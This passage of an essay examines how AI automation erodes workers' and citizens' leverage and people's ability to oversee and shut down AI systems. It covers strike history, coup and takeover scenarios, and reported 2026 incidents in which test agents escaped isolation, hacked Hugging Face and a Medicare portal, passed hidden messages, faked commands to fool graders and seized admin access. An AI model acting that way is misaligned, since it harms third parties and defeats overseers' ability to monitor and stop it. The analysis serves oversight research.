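Replacing the strikers with fully qualified controllers took much longer. In 1986, the GAO reported that the FAA could not quickly add qualified controllers, and its consultant judged the system less safe than before the strike. The GAO recommended restricting air traffic until staffing improved. In September 1990, the FAA had 10,800 fully qualified controllers, still about 2,400 fewer than before the strike, according to the GAO's *Limited Success Rebuilding Staff and Finalizing Aging Aircraft Plan*.

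The striking air traffic controllers were right that they were hard to replace, but they still lost, because the stand-ins only had to be good enough to keep most planes flying while the FAA trained new people. An employer could use an AI system to defeat a strike in the same way, long before the system was as good as the staff. A power company whose software could run the grid at 80% of normal output, with more faults than usual, might decide to wait out a strike.

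The controllers also lacked allies. Most airline pilots opposed the strike, and the 33,000 members of the pilots' union watched more carefully for other aircraft, which helped make up for the stand-ins' tiredness. If those pilots had refused to fly, the stand-ins would have had no planes to direct. Butterworth and colleagues quote the labour expert Harley Shaiken, who noted that American janitors had since won strikes although their jobs took less skill. The janitors had support from other unions and their communities, while the controllers had relied on their skills alone. This fits Emerson's theory that weaker parties can gain power by acting together and by cutting off the stronger party's alternatives.

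UTA Libraries' *The 1981 PATCO Strike* reports that the FAA started hiring new air traffic controllers two weeks after the strike began, and that many of these recruits later helped to form another union. They began organising within five years, over much the same complaints about long hours, old equipment and dictatorial managers. An employer who replaced strikers with AI systems would not expect the systems to organise or strike, but would then depend on them and on whoever supplied them.

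### The price of a refusal

Both strikes fit a simple model:

cost of a refusal = loss per day × days needed to replace the workers

In Northern Ireland the daily loss was enormous, because hardly anything works without electricity and the government had no replacements it was confident it could use. In the United States, replacements reduced the daily loss almost immediately.

Leverage is weaker when the damage falls on someone who isn't making the decision, as in the 1981 US air traffic controllers' strike. American air transport was then a $30 billion-a-year business, or about $82 million a day, and the shortest training course for new controllers lasted 17 weeks. If all flights had stopped for that long, the industry would have lost nearly $10 billion in revenue. With 80% of flights running, the loss would have been about $2 billion, which is still more than the estimated cost of the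 controllers' demands. But the government had less reason to give in than the model might suggest, because the airlines bore most of the loss and the government had to consider what other federal employees would ask for if the strike succeeded.

The model also shows what happens as a workforce shrinks. Suppose a data-centre company would lose $10 million a day if all its technicians refused to work, and would need 30 days to replace them, losing $300 million in total. Suppose also that each technician would stay loyal in a dispute for a payment of $500,000.

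| Technicians | Days to replace them | Cost of a full refusal | Cost per technician | Cost of buying everyone's loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 30 | $300 million | $30,000 | $5 billion |
| 100 | 30 | $300 million | $3 million | $50 million |
| 100 | 1 | $10 million | $100,000 | $50 million |
| 100 | 0 | $0 | $0 | $50 million |

If the staff falls from 10,000 to 100 and the company would still lose as much per day if they refused to work, each technician's leverage rises a hundredfold. But buying their loyalty, which would have been prohibitively expensive with 10,000 people, would now cost a sixth of what a refusal would. The company could also coerce them much more easily, since it could watch all 100 and would know where their families lived. Once it can replace them in a day, it has no reason to buy their loyalty or coerce them, and if it can replace them immediately, it loses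 nothing when they refuse.

Emerson expected groups to treat their least replaceable members well for this reason. Money and prestige make those members want to stay, which gives the group some power over them. The last hundred technicians could become very well paid, and they would have little reason to risk that for the 9,900 who had already left. They would still have leverage, but it would therefore no longer protect most people.

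A hundred people can organise more easily than 10,000, and they may refuse for reasons that money can't change. But if the company needs only 60 of them to keep running, the other 40 can refuse without much effect.

People would usually lose their leverage gradually. For example, each improvement in an AI laboratory's agents would make a walkout by its engineers less disruptive, and the engineers might not notice this until they walked out.

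### Why institutions look after people

Economies, states and cultures depend on people, just as employers do. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that these systems have served people tolerably well partly because they couldn't function without them. People also influence these systems deliberately, such as by voting or boycotting a company. The paper suggests that dependence may matter more than this deliberate influence, but is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

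Governments need people to work, pay taxes and serve as soldiers, so they have had reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Even dictators have needed an educated workforce, and Kulveit and colleagues say this need helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies over two generations. If AI systems did most of the work and companies paid taxes on the profits, a government could neglect its people's education without losing much revenue.

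The loss of leverage when people are no longer needed has been compared with the position of citizens in rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens. Such a state can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal, and the rest of the population has less say.

A government might respond to mass unemployment by sharing out the income from AI. Kulveit and colleagues want people to be able to meet their needs, but they warn that redistribution would move the problem somewhere else. Someone who now pays $15,000 a year in tax and receives $5,000 in benefits might later pay nothing and receive $30,000. The state would no longer depend on her taxes, and she would depend more on its payments. In Emerson's terms, both changes would shift the balance of power toward the state.

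People could lose their leverage without anyone intending it. Companies that profit from AI can spend some of the profit on lobbying and advertising, which helps them automate further. A politician who relies on AI systems to draft and explain laws may sincerely believe that voters are still in charge. Kulveit and colleagues think that disempowerment could begin in a prosperous society with low crime and excellent public services.

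Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar comparison with oil in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), an essay series named after the "resource curse" that affects many countries rich in minerals. They focus more on the people who remain in charge. They argue that governments and companies invest in ordinary people because those people produce wealth. Once AI produces it, powerful people would gain more by spending on more AI, and would have less reason to pay for schools, roads or hospitals that mainly benefit everyone else.

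Oil states are an imperfect comparison. An oil state still needs engineers, police officers and soldiers, so a state that lived on AI income could depend even less on its people. But AI might also make goods so cheap that keeping everyone comfortable would cost a government very little. People could then be well off without having any power to make the government keep providing for them.

### Leaders who need no cooperation

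People could lose the same influence faster if AI systems replaced soldiers and civil servants. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the fact that nobody can seize or keep control of a country alone. Even a dictator needs soldiers to use force and officials to carry out decisions, and any of them may refuse. If AI systems could do those jobs, a small group, or even one person, might no longer need anyone else's consent.

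They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state might replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are openly loyal to him instead of to the law. Someone at an AI company might secretly train its models to serve one person, and those models could later end up in government offices and military robots. Or a few people might keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan strategy, persuade the public or break into computer systems, at a level nobody else could match.

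Soldiers have strong leverage in a coup because it happens too quickly for a general to replace a regiment that refuses to take part. Machines that always obeyed would remove that leverage, and a coup wouldn't require many of them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army didn't intervene. A country could therefore become vulnerable to such a coup while nearly all its people still had jobs.

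Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower effect of replacing soldiers and police officers with machines. Human security forces limit a government because they come from the population, so a government that hurts their families may find that nobody will defend it. With machines, the government would no longer face individuals who might refuse an order, or a larger group whose anger it had to consider. AI surveillance might also let it stop protests before they grew large.

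The argument about coups depends less on economics than the other two do, which makes it easier to check. Observers can ask whether military AI will carry out an unlawful order, and who can change its instructions. The answers could be reassuring in one country and alarming in another that uses the same technology. An AI system that refused illegal commands more reliably than soldiers do would make a coup harder.

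### If a misaligned AI system needs people

So far, people have dealt with other people, who have families, reputations and often a conscience. A misaligned AI system might have none of these, so its need for people could be its only reason to keep them alive. Similarly, the attendants in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* could expect kind treatment only while they were useful to the machines.

An AI system would have good reasons to behave well while it still depended on people. A hostile system might therefore act much like a trustworthy one until it no longer needed them, so good behaviour during that period would be weak evidence of how a system would act later.

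*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander (who also wrote the story of the battery company) and colleagues, follows this reasoning to its conclusion. In the scenario, an American company develops an AI system with goals of its own, and the US government keeps using it because of competition with China. AI systems then direct the building of a huge robot economy in special zones where few of the usual rules apply. Many people lose their jobs but receive generous payments, and life seems to be improving. The two countries' AI systems appear to make peace between the countries, but they have actually agreed to divide the future between themselves.

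In one ending of the scenario, the robots no longer need people by 2030 and are running out of room to expand. The AI then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other ending, the company switches off the dangerous system in time and builds safer ones, but a small committee ends up controlling them.

In the story, the AI loses its reason to keep people alive when the robots become self-sufficient, but it doesn't kill them until they are in its way. A system that needed nobody might ignore people for a long time if they couldn't threaten it and it had no use for the land they lived on. Their safety would be precarious, because they would have nothing to bargain with if the system's plans changed.

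The story is a scenario, not evidence that AI systems would behave like this. It requires a system that has lasting goals, hides them from its developers and can wait for years. If people still ran the factories when they discovered those goals, they would have great leverage, but they would have to agree to use it. The system could meanwhile offer individual companies and countries large rewards for not joining in.

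An AI system that needs some people doesn't have a reason to keep all of them. It would have to keep its technicians and the people who feed them, house them and treat them when they are ill. Under Emerson's equation, people are protected only if the system depends on them, directly or through others.

Owners could lose leverage as well. A company that dismisses its engineers depends more on its AI system, and has no alternative if nobody else can run the service. This dependence gives the system power over the company. A system without goals of its own might never use that power, but a supplier who can withdraw the system might use it.

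### Could votes, property and law last longer?

People already have many rights that don't depend on being useful to anyone. Most pensioners, for example, no longer work, yet they own houses and shares, they can vote, and few democratic politicians would dare to cut their pensions sharply. Courts also protect people who are too ill to work. If usefulness were the only source of power, these groups would be much worse off.

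Pensioners show that a large minority can keep its rights after its work is no longer needed. But they live among people who still work, most of whom have parents and expect to grow old. Their example is weaker evidence about a society in which the government needs hardly anybody. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue in such a society, but they expect governments to risk less by ignoring the results or taking away civil liberties.

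Someone who owns shares in a robot company can live on the dividends without working for the company. That protection lasts only as long as courts recognise her claim and somebody enforces it, and people without shares don't have it.

Emerson saw legal authority as the product of a coalition. A dean can make a professor hand in grades on time because the rest of the faculty would support the demand. If the dean ordered the professor to polish the dean's car, the faculty would side with the professor. But their support protects the professor only because the dean needs the faculty. A dean who could run the university without professors would have less reason to care whose side they took.

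Law can still protect people once they are no longer needed. Officials obey laws out of habit and conviction as well as fear, and developers could train AI systems to respect the law too. A constitution that people strengthened while they had leverage might last long after they lost it. But it would then depend on the values of whoever or whatever enforced it, and people would find it harder to repair if it failed.

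Norway is the usual counterexample to the comparison with oil. It found large oil reserves in 1969 and is still one of the world's most democratic countries, so a democracy can survive income that doesn't come from people's work. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found the oil, which supports the idea that countries should strengthen their institutions before such income arrives.

Norway is a limited test, however, because it still taxes its workers and can't function without nurses, teachers, police officers and oil platform crews. Oil gave the state another source of money but replaced hardly any workers. A closer test would be a democracy whose government could also collect taxes, keep order and deliver services without workers, but no such country exists.

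### Would people resist?

Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that scenarios like gradual disempowerment treat the public as onlookers. He says that Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways in which one change makes the next one worse, but leave out the reactions that could slow the process. Societies have often reacted against the conditions that inventions helped to create, he writes, sometimes violently. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s.

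He imagines a conflict between two blocs, one made up of the AI industry's owners and the people whose living depends on it, and the other of people who have experienced AI mainly as a loss of work or freedom. Their conflict could stop the spread of AI, speed it up or split a country. He also expects countries to go different ways, since the European Union, China and the United States have very different laws and institutions. These differences make gradual disempowerment, which is supposed to be global and permanent, less likely to happen everywhere at once. He thinks *AI 2027* may be more realistic in that respect because it includes a struggle between states.

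Jedlička's objection is a good reason to doubt that the change would go smoothly, but a less convincing reason to expect a different outcome, because people can resist fiercely and still lose. He says that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. He suggests that the people whose jobs AI threatens may organise better than earlier workers did, since many are highly skilled professionals. But the air traffic controllers were highly skilled and had a militant union, and the FAA still replaced them.

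Differences between countries may give people more leverage than protests do. Even if an American company had dismissed its own staff, chip workers or governments in Taiwan or the Netherlands could still hold up its supplies. That leverage would last only until the company or the US government had built replacements at home.

Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden change in society caused by people expecting superhuman AI, whether or not it ever arrives. He argues that if enough people believed AI was about to make them unnecessary, they might force a change of course while companies and governments still needed them. He mentions the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI while studios still needed writers. Under the model above, early resistance like theirs has the best chance of working.

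He doesn't claim that it will. He accepts that events might follow the gradual scenarios for years before any revolt, that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order, and that an advanced AI might see unrest coming or even cause it. People would also have to give up wages now to prevent a loss that many of them didn't yet believe would happen.

A failed strike can leave an employer less dependent on its workers. After the 1981 air traffic controllers' strike, the FAA planned to rebuild its workforce with several thousand fewer controllers, according to the GAO. An AI company that survived a walkout would know which unfilled jobs had come closest to shutting it down, and would probably automate those first.

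## Can people supervise or stop a system they no longer operate?

When an employer automates its staff's jobs, it also loses work that it didn't know it was paying for. Nobody hired the baristas in Stockholm to supervise their AI manager, but they knew that the kitchen had no stove and could notice if the manager's plans required one. People who operate a system every day help oversee it in at least five such ways, few of which appear in their job descriptions.

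### What leaves with the staff

An engineer on shift knows the system's current condition, including which pump has been noisy since Tuesday and what last night's update changed. After she leaves, the company still has manuals, diagrams and logs, but they describe the system as it was when somebody last updated them. Outside auditors can read these, but they may visit only once or twice a year. If the system rewrites its own software, their report could be out of date before they finish it.

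She can also see and smell things that the system doesn't report. If the display shows a normal temperature and she smells burning, she will doubt the display. Without her, nearly everything the owner learns about the system comes through the system itself. Auditors can restore some of this independent information if they bring their own instruments and arrive unannounced. If they work only from records the system produced, they can give a new opinion of those records but can't add evidence.

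Manual fallback means that people can run a system by hand when its automation fails or is switched off. The manual controls may remain after the staff leave, but an owner has little reason to maintain controls that nobody uses. Auditors can hold a drill to test the fallback, but they can't replace the operators, because running a power station by hand, for example, takes a trained crew on every shift.

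Staff can also reach the equipment. A security guard with a key can enter a data centre, but he would need to know which of several hundred identical cabinets to disconnect and what else would stop if he did. An inspector could keep keys and a current plan of the building, but she would still have to travel there.

An employee who sees something wrong can object to her manager, or go to a regulator or newspaper without waiting for an inquiry. Once AI systems replace these employees, the remaining witnesses are customers, suppliers and victims, who see only what affects them. Auditors can be good witnesses, but often only on the questions the owner lets them ask.

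### Bainbridge's ironies

The compromise of keeping a few people as supervisors often works badly, for reasons the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote mainly about the control rooms of industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits.

Designers who consider operators unreliable try to automate everything and leave people the tasks they couldn't automate. Operators have to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Both tasks need skills that people get from running the plant themselves, but the machine now does the routine work that would have given them practice.

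An experienced operator changes a plant's output smoothly with very few adjustments, while a beginner repeatedly overshoots and overcorrects. Skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may be a beginner again when he has to take over. He also takes over when something unusual has gone wrong and running the plant takes more skill than on an ordinary day. Bainbridge adds that operators of manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, which someone taking over in an emergency doesn't have time to do.

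Watching an automated system is also hard. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display where hardly anything happened for more than about half an hour. The plant therefore needs an automatic alarm, but somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. Managers sometimes make operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic controls can also compensate for a fault, so that operators don't see it until the controls can no longer keep up.

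A computer can weigh more factors than a person and decide faster, so nobody can check each decision as it happens. The supervisor can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called the supervisor's job "an impossible task". If the company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is hard to say whether to accept the computer's decision or the supervisor's when they disagree.

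She suggested letting operators run the plant by hand briefly in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. Where people must check a computer's decisions in detail, she thought the computer should decide in a way and at a pace they could follow, even if this was less efficient. She also thought the most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators would get the least practice. A company that automated to save on wages has little reason to take these measures.

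*Ironies of Automation* is a short argument that relies on other people's experiments, and it dates from 1983, when computers followed rules that somebody had written out in full. A modern AI system could explain a decision in ordinary language or invent rare faults for people to practise on. Flying has become much safer as cockpits have become more automated, so passengers can gain even if pilots lose some of their skill. But airlines kept two pilots and paid for simulator training, much as Bainbridge recommended, so their safety record is weaker evidence about a company that keeps neither.

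A more recent paper on her work, *The ironies of human factors* (2025), argues that engineers tend to treat variation in how people work as a fault to remove, even though few of their own solutions would work without it. For example, a procedure that omits a rare case may succeed for years because staff quietly depart from it whenever that case comes up. An AI system trained on the written procedure would not learn these departures.

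### Do people lose skills when AI helps them?

The best-known numbers come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence that doctors perform worse without AI after getting used to it.

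Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors did without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before the change and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth of their earlier rate.

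Budzyń and colleagues didn't assign doctors or patients at random, so something other than lost skill may explain part of the fall. For example, the patients may have been healthier in the later months, or the doctors may have used AI for the people most likely to have adenomas. Adjusting for known differences between patients didn't remove the effect, but it can't correct for unrecorded differences.

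A larger trial in Norway found no clear loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found a growth at least 5 millimetres across in 28.3% of procedures before using AI and in 27.2% after giving it up. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had AI, but without it they were no better or worse than at the start, after adjustment for differences between patients. Between the first phase and the last, the rate fell for six doctors, rose for five and stayed about the same for two.

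The Norwegian trial can't rule out a fairly large loss. Its margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. Some of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 procedures in the last phase.

Pedersen and colleagues think the different designs may explain the different results. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients during the same months, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. The loss may therefore disappear once doctors have worked without AI for a while. That would help a hospital that planned to give up AI over a few months. But if a hospital's AI failed overnight, its doctors would have been using it the day before, as in Poland.

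Learning with AI does not necessarily make people worse at working without it. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had trained with AI did better in later independent work than doctors who had trained without it. The study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so differences in talent could easily have produced the result.

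All these doctors still performed colonoscopies every week, and the AI only pointed out possible growths. Operators of a fully automated plant would get much less practice, so they would probably lose more skill than the doctors did. The colonoscopy studies don't show how much more, because spotting growths on a screen is a much narrower task than those operators would face.

### Ukraine's grid, 2015

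On 23 December 2015, attackers took remote control of computers at three regional electricity companies in Ukraine and opened circuit breakers, cutting off about 225,000 customers. The companies' staff drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power to most customers within about six hours. The damaged control systems took far longer to repair, and staff operated parts of the network by hand for months.

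The staff could do this because they still had most of what is lost when operators leave. They saw the lights go out, so they knew something was wrong without relying on the computers. They knew which breakers to close and in what order, they had vehicles and keys, and the equipment still had hand controls. A more modern grid with fewer local crews might have stayed dark longer after the same attack.

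The blackout was also fairly easy to recognise as a failure, and nobody doubted that the power should be restored. The AI incidents of 2026 were much harder to notice.

### Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack, with some of the usual safeguards off and in an environment that was supposed to isolate them from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents got out through a shared service that supplied them with software. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. Nobody had told them to do this, and they were trying to score well on the hacking test, some of which was probably impossible to pass honestly.

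OpenAI's staff had seen parts of this behaviour well before the break-in. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Investigators traced it to a hacking test and found the message board again, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded and crashed the software service. Staff then discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it, so they took it offline and cancelled the agents' credentials.

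They brought a rebuilt version online on 6 July and resumed the tests on 7 July. Early on 8 July, agents got back on the internet by another route, and later that day they set up a new message board. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of agents communicating with one another, and accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

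Hugging Face noticed the break-in first. Its monitoring software, which uses a language model to separate important security signals from routine ones, flagged the intrusion, according to SecurityBrief UK. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) counts about 17,600 actions by the attacking agents over four and a half days, ending on 13 July after the security team cut the agents' network access. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to a system of autonomous AI agents. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether its own data was safe.

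OpenAI found the connection because of a separate alert on 19 July about unusual account activity. Early on 20 July, staff deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. Later that day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, which had already replaced two of them after the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the address of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

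Attributing the attack therefore required people willing to compare Hugging Face's records of what the intruders did with OpenAI's records of what its agents had collected. If the agents had attacked another part of OpenAI instead, no second company would have had records to compare.

The incident shows that employing engineers isn't enough. OpenAI's engineers noticed the agents' behaviour three times before the break-in and fixed one flaw, but they didn't realise that the agents would look for another. Because OpenAI still had plenty of engineers, the incident can't show what would happen at a company without any.

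Outside investigators supplied some of what the staff could not, within limits that OpenAI set. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices for METR, the non-profit that also assessed Anthropic. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

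Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked Wijk and colleagues to look only at the week from 7 to 13 July. They give 26 June as the formal start of the review period, but nearly all the records they reviewed dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI's own investigation was outside their scope, and they were asked about the agents, not the on-call staff who let the June test continue. OpenAI could also redact non-public information. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but admit that while editing they considered that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again.

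### Medicare, June 2026

An OpenAI agent had also broken into an Australian government website on 19 June, and people took far longer to notice. The agent was researching medical spending. When it failed to get non-public data from one agency, it tried a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and got in at around four or five in the morning, Australian time. OpenAI later told the government that it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

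The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the break-in in August, while reviewing old tests and training runs because of the Hugging Face attack. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes documents that a minister released to parliament. According to these documents, OpenAI's security team had written up the incident by 12 August but didn't tell the government until 10 September, when OpenAI emailed an address where members of the public can report security problems. Staff at Services Australia, the responsible agency, found the email in a daily check of the inbox almost 36 hours later, exactly 12 weeks after the break-in. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email was sent.

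The Australian government depended on OpenAI to tell it about the break-in, because nothing had stopped working and nobody in Australia had a reason to look. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in October that the break-in "might not have been discovered" without the email. He said the company had waited to learn more of the facts, and that it had been wrong to wait. By then OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

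### From noticing to switching off

To stop a system in time, people have to notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide to act, reach the off switch and accept the consequences of using it. A failure at any step leaves the system running. If each step had a 90% chance of success and the steps were independent, all five would succeed only about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). In practice they aren't independent, since people who don't understand a problem will also find it harder to decide what to do about it.

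Time matters as much as success:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to reach the switch < time until serious harm

In the Hugging Face case, about 76 hours passed between the agents' return to the internet on 8 July and the first time they extracted secrets from Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. OpenAI's staff could have stopped the tests in that time if they had noticed, but they took 12 days to connect their agents with the attack. They had much less time in the Medicare break-in, because the agent seems to have got in within about an hour.

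On 27 June, people had noticed the behaviour and partly understood it, but the weak point was deciding what to do. OpenAI now expects staff who receive a serious alert to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. It is also working on tools that would end a test automatically if nobody responds, and is clarifying who has the authority to stop or restart one. These rules are sensible for a laboratory, but at a payments company they could stop card payments across the country because an engineer needed 40 minutes to understand a warning.

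Shutting down an AI system can be slow, even for its owner. OpenAI began the shutdown on 20 July. By 23 July, staff reported that they had stopped all work involving the family of models behind most of the attack, but on 29 July they found another version still running. A large AI system may run as many copies on many machines, so switching it off can mean finding them all. On 19 July, agents had gained administrator control of some of OpenAI's servers and obtained credentials for its security monitoring tool. A command to stop is less reliable if it has to pass through machines that the system controls. People can still cut the power, but that also stops everything else on the same supply.

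Even a switch that works may be too dangerous to use. Bainbridge distinguished between processes that people can shut down and those they must keep stable, such as an aircraft in flight. If an AI system orders a hospital's drugs, schedules its operations and monitors its patients, switching it off could kill people. Without electronic payments, many people couldn't buy food or fuel. A power cut would disrupt both hospitals and payments, and perhaps the telephones engineers need to restore power.

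A simplified rule shows how this affects the decision. Suppose that stopping the system would prevent all the harm from a fault, if there is one. Stopping is then worthwhile if:

probability that the fault is real > cost of stopping ÷ harm from carrying on

If running a system with a real fault would cost $1 billion and stopping it would cost $10 million, a 1% chance of a real fault is enough to justify stopping. If the economy comes to depend on the system, so that stopping it would cost $600 million, the chance has to exceed 60%. The people in charge can still switch the system off, and a fault would do just as much damage, but they need far stronger evidence to justify stopping and may no longer have any engineers who could provide it.

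A manual fallback lowers that threshold. If staff could keep four-fifths of the service running by hand, stopping might cost $120 million instead of $600 million, and a 12% chance would be enough to justify it. Owners who let the fallback decay make shutting the system down harder to justify, even if they test the off switch every month. Even an AI system with no goals of its own could become almost impossible to switch off because it was useful.

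The calculation also assumes that the decision-maker counts everyone's losses. A manager who would lose her job over a false alarm, but not over a disaster that nobody foresaw, will wait longer than she should under the rule. In the OpenAI tests, customers would have lost nothing from a pause, and the on-call staff still let the June run continue.

### Would AI monitors do better than tired people?

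AI monitors can read far more than people can, and they don't lose concentration after half an hour. Hugging Face used AI to catch the intruders and AI agents to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. OpenAI has been using its own models to review about 50 petabytes of data for other incidents, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, according to Information Age. Wijk and colleagues say that a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had.

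OpenAI claims that its current monitoring, in which AI reads the written reasoning and actions of other AI systems, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. That is plausible, since the agents often described their plans openly. But the company is assessing its own monitoring against an attack it already understood, and the claim would be more convincing if the monitor caught something that nobody had described to it. An alert alone would not have been enough, because staff had investigated an earlier alert two weeks before the break-in and let the test continue.

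AI monitors could replace human oversight only if several conditions were met, and each needs its own evidence. One is that the monitor must not share the weaknesses of the system it watches. Two monitors that each miss 10% of problems for unrelated reasons will together miss only 1%, but two copies of one model may miss the same 10%, in which case the second catches nothing that the first missed.

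The METR investigation had this difficulty. The investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying, and one played down a plainly deceptive act. The investigating agents also overlooked a large amount of data and reported nonexistent differences between two sets of records. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that the agents had lied to them, but weren't confident that they would have noticed a lie.

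The monitor also needs records that the other system can't change. Many of the attacking agents tried to disguise their actions because they wrongly expected an automated grader to read their records and fail them for cheating. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 7% of the records they studied contained faked commands, all small-scale and easy to spot. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its monitors use. Both findings can be true if the monitors read a different copy of the records, but someone outside the company would have to check that. Both findings also leave out any forgery that went undetected.

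False alarms need to be rare as well. OpenAI's search for old incidents covered billions of runs. If a monitor wrongly flagged one run in 100,000, a billion runs would produce 10,000 false alarms, and reviewing each for half an hour would take 5,000 hours. People who have dismissed thousands of false alarms may not look carefully at the next one. The company could use another AI system to sort the alarms, but then it would have to know how many real ones that system dismissed.

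Somebody must also be able to act on a good alert. A perfect monitor would help people notice a problem sooner, and perhaps understand it sooner, but hospitals would depend on the system just as much as before. The owner could let the monitor switch the system off by itself. That would be fast, but it would give the monitor power over everyone who relied on the service, and people would then need a way to stop the monitor.

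Bainbridge's question about who notices a broken alarm also applies to AI monitors. A company could test its monitor by regularly planting misbehaviour and counting how much the monitor caught. Bainbridge warned against planting faults to keep human operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting the machine, but an AI monitor need not react that way. However, the test would cover only the kinds of misbehaviour someone had thought to plant. Before July 2026, few people would have thought of agents passing notes to one another in folder names.

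## What would happen to jobs and wages?

A company that replaces its human supervisors with AI monitors saves their salaries, and the supervisors have to look for other work. In the United States they would currently have a fair chance of finding it. American employers did cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). But the unemployment rate fell to its lowest since January 2025, and The Standard's *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4.0%* (2026) reports 1.09 job openings for every unemployed person.

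Jobs and unemployment can fall together because the workforce is shrinking. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the workforce lost a million people in a year, mainly through retirement and tighter immigration rules. Hourly wages rose by 3% over the same year and prices by about 3.7%, so an hour's pay bought slightly less than before.

AI affects total employment in both directions. The boom in AI investment helped factories add 13,000 jobs in November and construction firms 8,000. Samuel Tombs, an economist at Pantheon Macroeconomics, expects hiring to slow in early 2027, partly because companies will use AI for work that people used to do. If AI replaced 20,000 clerks in a month when data-centre projects hired 20,000 builders, total employment wouldn't change, so researchers have to compare groups of workers to find any effect of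 AI.

### The gap among young workers

The best-known comparison is by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* They used monthly records of 3.5 to 5 million American employees from ADP, a payroll company. They sorted occupations into five groups by how far AI could do their tasks, and followed employment from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026.

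Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three:

shortfall = 1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) ≈ 19%

Young people's employment in exposed jobs is 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with their employment in other jobs. The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap. Employment at these firms grew by about 6% overall and 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so there is no sign of widespread job losses.

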